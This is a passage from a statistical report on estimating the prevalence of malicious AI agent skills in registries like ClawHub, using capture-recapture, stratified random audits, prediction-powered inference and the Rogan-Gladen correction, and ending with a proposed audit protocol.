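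### The direction of each error

The table assumes two lists and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, with only one thing going wrong at a time:

| Act | Effect on the counts | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding items from every scanner | The items are missing from both lists and the overlap | Too low, by the number hidden |
| Making items harder, but not impossible, for both scanners to find | The overlap is larger than independence would give | Too low |
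| Making some items visible only to the first scanner and others only to the second | The overlap shrinks more than the lists do | Too high |
| Copying another scanner's finds | The overlap grows faster than the copier's list | Too low with two lists, either way with three |
| Uploading copies that both scanners recognise | Both lists and the overlap grow by about the same number | Near the number of listings, but far above the number of different attacks |
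| Uploading copies that only one scanner recognises | One list grows and the overlap does not | Too high |
| Planting harmless decoys | The lists gain false entries | Usually too high |
| Removing reported items before the second scan | The overlap shrinks much more than the second list | Too high |
| Removing items at random between scans | The second list and the overlap shrink in proportion | None for the first date, too high for the second |
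| Adding malicious items, or making harmless ones malicious, between scans | The second list grows and the overlap does not | Too high for the first date, none for the second |

Several of these problems usually happen together. ClawHavoc involved copies, shared reports and removals within about a week, so nobody could tell from the overlap alone whether an estimate for that week was too high or too low.

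### Whether more lists would help

Adding more scanners does not help if they have the same blind spot as the existing ones. In the first example, where no scanner could find 300 of the 1,000 skills, ten independent scanners would still give an estimate of 700, with an even narrower interval.

Adding SkillSpector, a different kind of scanner, barely changed the estimate for ClawHub. VirusTotal and static analysis together flagged 154 of the 206 skills that the registry judged malicious, and the estimate from those two scanners was 177. SkillSpector flagged 14, of which 12 were among the 154. Treating the first two scanners as one list and SkillSpector as the other gives 154 × 14 / 12, or about 180. However, the overlap of 12 is small enough that the interval still includes 206.

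Adding more lists can even make an estimate worse when people refer cases from one list to another. Jones and colleagues examined English records of people who used opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–2010. Three lists, from treatment services, arrests and probation, contained 192,551 people. Four log-linear models fitted the counts perfectly and gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. Under the usual rules, researchers would choose the highest total, which experts considered impossible. With a list of prisoners added, the best-fitting model gave a total of 1,614,000.

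A new list helps when it can include items that the existing lists cannot, and when its makers find those items independently. User reports might qualify. In the example with 300 hidden skills, the two scanners together find 525. Suppose users report a tenth of all malicious skills, or 100, whether or not a scanner can find them. About 52 or 53 of those are also on the scanners' combined list, so the estimate is about 1,000, with an interval of roughly 820 to 1,160. These 100 reports improve the estimate more than any number of similar scanners would.

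User reports are also biased because people are more likely to report popular skills and attacks they notice. If users reported the hidden skills half as often as the others, the estimate would be 850, which is better than 700 but still too low. The surest way to give every item the same chance of being included is to choose items at random, as in an audit of unflagged skills.

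## Random audits as a check and a correction

In a random audit, experts examine a random sample of items, so a publisher can't avoid selection by evading scanners. The audit can estimate prevalence by itself, and it can also serve as a second list that is independent because it was drawn at random.

### A list that is independent by design

Suppose an auditor selects each skill in a registry with the same probability *ψ*. On average, the audit contains a share *ψ* of the malicious skills that scanners have found and the same share of those they have missed. The true odds ratio between the scanners' list and the audit's list is therefore 1, and nobody has to guess it. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) describes this kind of design as the only way to guarantee independence in practice.

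Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, developed the method for places such as retirement homes, where residents can volunteer for a disease test. People with symptoms volunteer more often, so the results don't represent the other residents. Lyles and colleagues add a small random sample, which they call an anchor stream. It has to meet four conditions:

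- The sample is drawn after volunteering has closed, so neither list influences the other.
- Staff record positive and negative results and link them to individuals.
- Almost everyone selected can be tested.
- The test makes no errors.

For a registry, this means finalizing the scanners' list before drawing the audit sample, recording verdicts of harmless as well as malicious, and being able to open nearly every selected skill. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet.

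Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, and a security team has confirmed 60 of them as malicious. Experts then audit 1,000 skills at random and find 10 malicious ones, 6 of which the team already knew about. There are three ways to estimate the total:

| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 10,000 × 10 / 1,000 | 100 | 30 |
| Lincoln-Petersen | 60 × 10 / 6 | 100 | 24 |
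| Anchor stream | 60 + 4 / 0.1 | 100 | 19 |

The anchor-stream estimate is the number of known malicious skills plus *n*₀₁ / *ψ*, where *n*₀₁ is the number of new finds. Its variance is *n*₀₁(1 − *ψ*) / *ψ*². This estimate is the most precise of the three because it counts the 60 known skills exactly and uses the audit only to estimate the rest.

Lyles and colleagues simulated a community of 500 people, 50 of them infected, in which 90% of people with symptoms volunteered but only 20% of the others did. Estimates from a 10% random sample alone had a standard deviation of 20 cases. Adding the volunteers' results reduced this to 14, and the average estimate was still 50.

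Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, adapt the method to a first list that records only confirmed cases, which is what most security companies publish. If *w* is the share of the registry on that list and *p*\* is the malicious share of the audited skills that are not on it, the prevalence is

*w* + (1 − *w*) × *p*\*.

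In the example, this is 0.6% + 99.4% × 4/994, or 1.0%.

### When the first list contains false alarms

The audit can also measure the first list's precision. Ge and colleagues used such an audit to count breast cancer recurrences among 1,029 patients in Atlanta. Hospitals had reported 83 recurrences. Reviewers then examined the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, of which the hospitals had reported 14. The hospitals had also wrongly reported recurrences in 3 other patients in the sample.

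The reports therefore had a precision of 14/17, or 82%, so about 68 of the 83 were genuine. The reviewers had audited 19.3% of the patients without a report and found 17 recurrences among them, which scales up to about 88. The estimated total is 156, with a 95% interval of 119 to 199. Chapman's formula, which does not correct for false reports, gives 178, with an interval of 139 to 280.

Several scanners' lists can be merged into one before the audit, as Ge and colleagues also point out. Any dependence between the scanners then doesn't matter, because the audit measures how many genuine items the merged list misses. This avoids most of the modelling that three or more lists would otherwise require, at least for the registry from which the audit is drawn.

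### Auditing some groups more heavily

A stratified audit divides the registry into groups, such as flagged and unflagged skills, and draws a random sample from each. If group *h* has *N*ₕ skills, of which experts audit *n*ₕ and judge a share *p*ₕ malicious, the estimated total and its variance are

*D̂* = Σ *N*ₕ*p*ₕ

Var(*D̂*) = Σ *N*ₕ² × (1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ) × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / (*n*ₕ − 1).

Here is an invented registry of 50,000 skills, of which experts audit 2,000:

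| Scanner result | Skills | Audited | Found malicious | Estimated malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by two or more | 1,000 | 400 | 80 | 200 |
| Flagged by one | 9,000 | 600 | 12 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 40,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 50,000 | 2,000 | 93 | 420 |

The prevalence is 0.84%. The standard error is 65 skills, compared with 100 if the 2,000 audited skills had been drawn from the whole registry without groups. An ungrouped audit would need about 4,400 skills to match the stratified audit's precision.

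The usual interval, 292 to 548, is unreliable because it depends on a single malicious skill found among the unflagged ones. Combining exact limits for the three groups gives about 320 to 650. The upper end is further from the estimate than the lower end because one malicious skill in a sample of 1,000 could turn up even if more than 200 of the 40,000 were malicious.

These intervals remain wide enough even when publishers upload malicious skills in batches. The auditor draws skills individually from a fixed catalogue, so the variance formula holds however the malicious skills are distributed among publishers. An auditor who instead drew publishers and audited all their skills would need a different formula.

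Auditors can also give every item its own probability of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to measure the share of views that go to policy-violating content. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score. Pinterest then divides each selected item's contribution to the estimate by its selection probability, so a poor risk score widens the interval but does not bias the result.

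For the same number of labels, Pinterest's samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. But too much oversampling makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%, whereas using its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. With the fourth power, a violation with a low score is very unlikely to be selected but gets a very large weight if it is. A registry could use the same design to estimate prevalence per download by replacing views with downloads.

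### Many scanner labels and a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference starts from a scanner's results for the whole registry and uses a random audit to correct their average error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that this gives valid intervals in large samples without any assumption about how the scanner works. For a prevalence, the estimate is

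(flag share in the registry) − (flag share in the audit − expert share in the audit).

Suppose a scanner flags 7% of the 50,000 skills in a registry. Experts audit a random 1,000 of them and judge 50 malicious. The scanner had flagged 80 of the 1,000, including 40 of the 50 malicious ones. It therefore overstated the rate in the audit by 3 percentage points (8% instead of 5%), and the corrected estimate for the registry is 7% − 3% = 4%.

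The interval depends mainly on how often the scanner and the experts disagree. Here they disagree on 50 skills, as many as the experts judged malicious, so the scanner's results do not improve precision at all. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the scanner's results a weight *λ*, chosen to minimise the variance:

*θ̂* = expert share in the audit + *λ* × (flag share in the registry − flag share in the audit).

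| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone (*λ* = 0) | 5.0% | 0.69 points |
| Original method (*λ* = 1) | 4.0% | 0.71 points |
| Tuned method (*λ* = 0.48) | 4.5% | 0.55 points |

Grouping the audited skills by the scanner's result gives almost the same answer as the tuned method. Experts judged half of the flagged skills and 1.1% of the unflagged ones malicious. Weighting these rates by the shares of skills that were flagged (7%) and unflagged (93%) gives 4.5%. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that for yes-or-no labels, the tuned method is as precise in large samples as the best possible estimator of this general kind. A registry with one scanner can therefore use whichever calculation is easier to explain.

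The basic method is old, and Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians call it the difference estimator. It requires the audited skills to be a random sample of the population the estimate covers, and existing sets of labelled skills are seldom random samples of it.

### The ClawHub audit

Xiong and Zhang checked ClawHub's three scanners (a language-model scanner, a static-analysis scanner and VirusTotal) against human judgement. They limited the audit to skills whose files they could match exactly to the scanned version. Of the 61,990 skills with a usable result from all three scanners, 276 met this condition. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of them, and none had flagged the other 154.

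They divided the flagged skills into seven groups by which scanners had flagged them, and the unflagged ones into three groups by how much evidence of privileged capabilities their text contained. They drew 80 flagged and 100 unflagged skills from these groups. Two annotators with seven and five years of experience independently judged all 180 without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They agreed that 69 skills deserved a flag and 111 did not.

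| Scanner | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% (52.86–70.17) | 81.28% (76.07–86.71) |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (16.53–27.27) | 95.38% (91.97–98.55) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19.44–31.08) | 84.54% (80.95–87.72) |

After weighting, the annotators would have flagged 24.16% of the skills that no scanner had flagged, or about 37 of the 154. The published error rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag, so the three scanners together missed about 35% of those.

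The annotators flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should review, such as a risk to privacy, data integrity or money. A carelessly written skill could qualify without any malicious intent, so these estimates do not measure how common malware is.

The pool is also not representative of ClawHub. It includes only skills whose latest version in June matched an archive from 20 March, so it leaves out anything added or updated since then. More than half of June's listings did not exist at the March cutoff. Xiong and Zhang expressly limit their rates to the pool of 276, so the 24.16% does not support an estimate of about 9,100 missed skills among the 37,842 unflagged ones in the registry.

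### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 that uses error rates measured elsewhere. If *ρ* is the true prevalence, *α* the sensitivity and *β* the specificity, the expected flag share is

*ρ*\* = *αρ* + (1 − *β*)(1 − *ρ*).

Solving for *ρ* gives

*ρ* = (*ρ*\* + *β* − 1) / (*α* + *β* − 1).

For rare conditions, the corrected prevalence depends heavily on the test's specificity. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If the test had wrongly flagged two of the 32,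 the estimate would have been about −1%, and if it had flagged none, 5.7%.

Applying the error rates from Xiong and Zhang's audit to their counts for the whole registry gives these results:

| | Language-model scanner | VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|
| Skills flagged | 22,863 | 4,853 |
| Skills with a usable result | about 64,800 | about 63,300 |
| Flag share | 35.3% | 7.7% |
| Corrected prevalence | 39% | −81% |

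A prevalence of −81% is impossible, and the choice of denominator can't explain it. Dividing by all 65,175 listings, or by the 61,990 with results from all three scanners, gives estimates of 39% to 43% for the language-model scanner and −79% to −83% for VirusTotal.

The audit implies that VirusTotal flags about 15.5% of the skills that don't deserve a flag. At that rate it should flag at least 15.5% of any registry, but it flagged only 7.7% of ClawHub. Even the upper end of the interval for its specificity implies a false-alarm rate of 12.3%, so chance in the audit probably doesn't explain the gap. VirusTotal evidently behaves differently on the pool than on the registry, since it flagged about 19% of the pool, two and a half times the share it flagged on ClawHub.

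The 39% estimate is also not well supported, though it looks plausible. The language-model scanner flagged about 35% of both the pool and the registry, so the formula returns the pool's prevalence of 38.8%. If VirusTotal's error rates did not carry over from the pool to the registry, there is little reason to trust that the language-model scanner's did.

Other studies have found similar failures. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected an AI judge's error rates for several product catalogues. One catalogue had only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a detector of faulty AI agent behaviour that flagged nothing in one dataset, so the formula had nothing to correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes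 unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1. For VirusTotal in the ClawHub audit, the sum is 1.097, so the formula multiplies any error in the flag share by about ten.

When experts can audit a random sample of the registry, the tuned prediction-powered method is a better choice than Rogan-Gladen. In the example with 1,000 audited skills, Rogan-Gladen gives 3.7% with a standard error of 0.89 percentage points, compared with 0.55 for the tuned method. Chen and colleagues prove that even the original prediction-powered method is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Rogan-Gladen is useful mainly when nobody can audit the registry and good evidence shows that the scanner's error rates carry over to it.

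### How many items to audit

If experts audit *n* randomly chosen skills and find nothing malicious, the 95% upper limit on the rate of malicious skills is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3 / *n*.

| Audited skills, none malicious | Upper limit on the rate | Equivalent number among 31,853 skills |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 320 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 160 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 32 |

The last column uses the 31,853 ClawHub skills that no scanner had flagged in the data from Koc and colleagues. Experts could therefore audit 300 of them and find nothing malicious while about 320 malicious skills remained. If only 50 are malicious, as the registry's reviewing system judged, an audit of 300 has a 62% chance of missing them all. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 50 remain, experts would have to audit about 1,850 skills and find none that are malicious.

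Estimating a low rate precisely takes more work than ruling out a high one. The relative standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of malicious skills found, so getting it down to 10% requires finding about 100. If 0.3% of skills are malicious, auditors would need to check about 33,000 skills to find that many, unless they oversample suspicious groups.

An existing list of confirmed cases also reduces the work. Rearranging the anchor-stream variance gives the share of a registry to audit:

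*ψ* = *p*(1 − *φ*) / [*Nσ*² + *p*(1 − *φ*)],

where *p* is the expected prevalence, *φ* the share of malicious skills already on the list and *σ* the desired standard error of the prevalence. For 50,000 skills with an expected prevalence of 0.5% and a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, experts would have to audit about 4,500 skills without a list. If the list already contained half of the malicious skills, they would need about 2,400.

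### What an audit can miss

A random audit needs a list to sample from. Nobody has a list of the skills that people share privately or keep in company repositories, and audits of public registries don't cover them.

Experts also make mistakes, and these affect the estimate most in the groups they sample least. In the invented registry, each audited skill in the unflagged group represents 40 skills, so wrongly judging one harmless skill malicious would add 40 to the estimate. A second expert should therefore recheck every malicious verdict in a heavily weighted group and a random sample of the harmless verdicts.

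Experts may reasonably disagree about where to draw the line, especially for definitions as broad as the one in the ClawHub audit. If they discuss their disagreements and reach a single verdict, also reporting the estimate from each expert's original judgements would show how much the result depends on the threshold. Experts should not see the scanner's result before judging, since it may sway them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the AI judge's verdict.

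The experts will also miss some attacks. If they recognise only 80% of the malicious skills they open, the estimate will be about 20% too low, however many skills they audit. Mixing known malicious skills into the audit gives some idea of how many they miss, although these planted skills, like Mills's planted defects, may be easier to find than real ones.

### A combined protocol

A random audit covers only the items in its sampling frame, but comparing overlapping lists can help estimate how many items the frame misses. The following protocol uses both methods to estimate the number of malicious public skills, starting with the hypothetical registry of 50,000 skills.

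1. **Fix the target.** Write down the definition of malicious, the rule for merging copies and the date, then save a copy of every skill. Xiong and Zhang lost access to two of their sources during their study, including the public repository of ClawHub's skill files.
2. **Scan and group.** Run all the scanners on the saved copy and group the skills by result. Include unreadable skills as their own group.
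3. **Audit the registry.** Draw a random sample from each group. Two experts judge each skill without seeing the scanner results. In the example, 2,000 audits give an estimate of 420 malicious skills, with an interval of about 320 to 650.
4. **Find a second source.** A search of code-sharing sites, made without using the registry, finds 20,000 distinct skills. Of these, 12,500 are also in the registry and 7,500 are not. People recheck a random sample of the matches and non-matches.
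5. **Estimate what neither source contains.** The registry has 37,500 skills that the search did not find. If the two sources are independent, the number missing from both is 37,500 × 7,500 / 12,500 = 22,500. Both probably favour popular skills, so the analyst allows an odds ratio of up to 2, which raises the number to 45,000.
6. **Audit the second source.** Experts judge 500 of the 7,500 skills found only by the search and find 10 malicious. The estimate is 150, with an interval of about 70 to 270.
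7. **Extend the estimate, and label it as an extension.** If the skills that neither source contains are malicious at the same 2% rate, they include 450 to 900 malicious ones.

| Part of the population | Skills | Estimated malicious | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | 50,000 | 420 | Random audit |
| Found only by the search | 7,500 | 150 | Random audit |
| In neither source | 22,500 to 45,000 | 450 to 900 | Odds ratio of 1 to 2, and an assumed rate of 2% |

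The first two rows add up to 570 malicious skills among 57,500, a prevalence of 1.0%. The last row could contain more malicious skills than the other two combined (900 to 1,800 if the true rate were 4%), but nobody has opened any of the skills in it, so it should stay separate from the audited total. None of the rows includes skills shared only in private.

A report on such a study should publish:

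- the definition, the unit, the date and the size of the frame, including how many items were unreadable or had been removed
- each scanner's version and threshold, with the number of items for every combination of flags
- the size of each group, the number audited, the selection probabilities and the random seed
- the number of dangerous items found in each group, since a rate alone hides how few there may be
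- how often the experts agreed before discussion, and whether they could see the scanner results
- the estimate and its interval, per item and, where the data allow, per download
- the rules for matching items across sources, the overlap and the errors found on rechecking
- the assumed range of dependence between sources, the reasons for it and the resulting estimate for items outside the frame
- the number of confirmed dangerous items
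- the kinds of attack that neither the scanners nor the experts could have recognised
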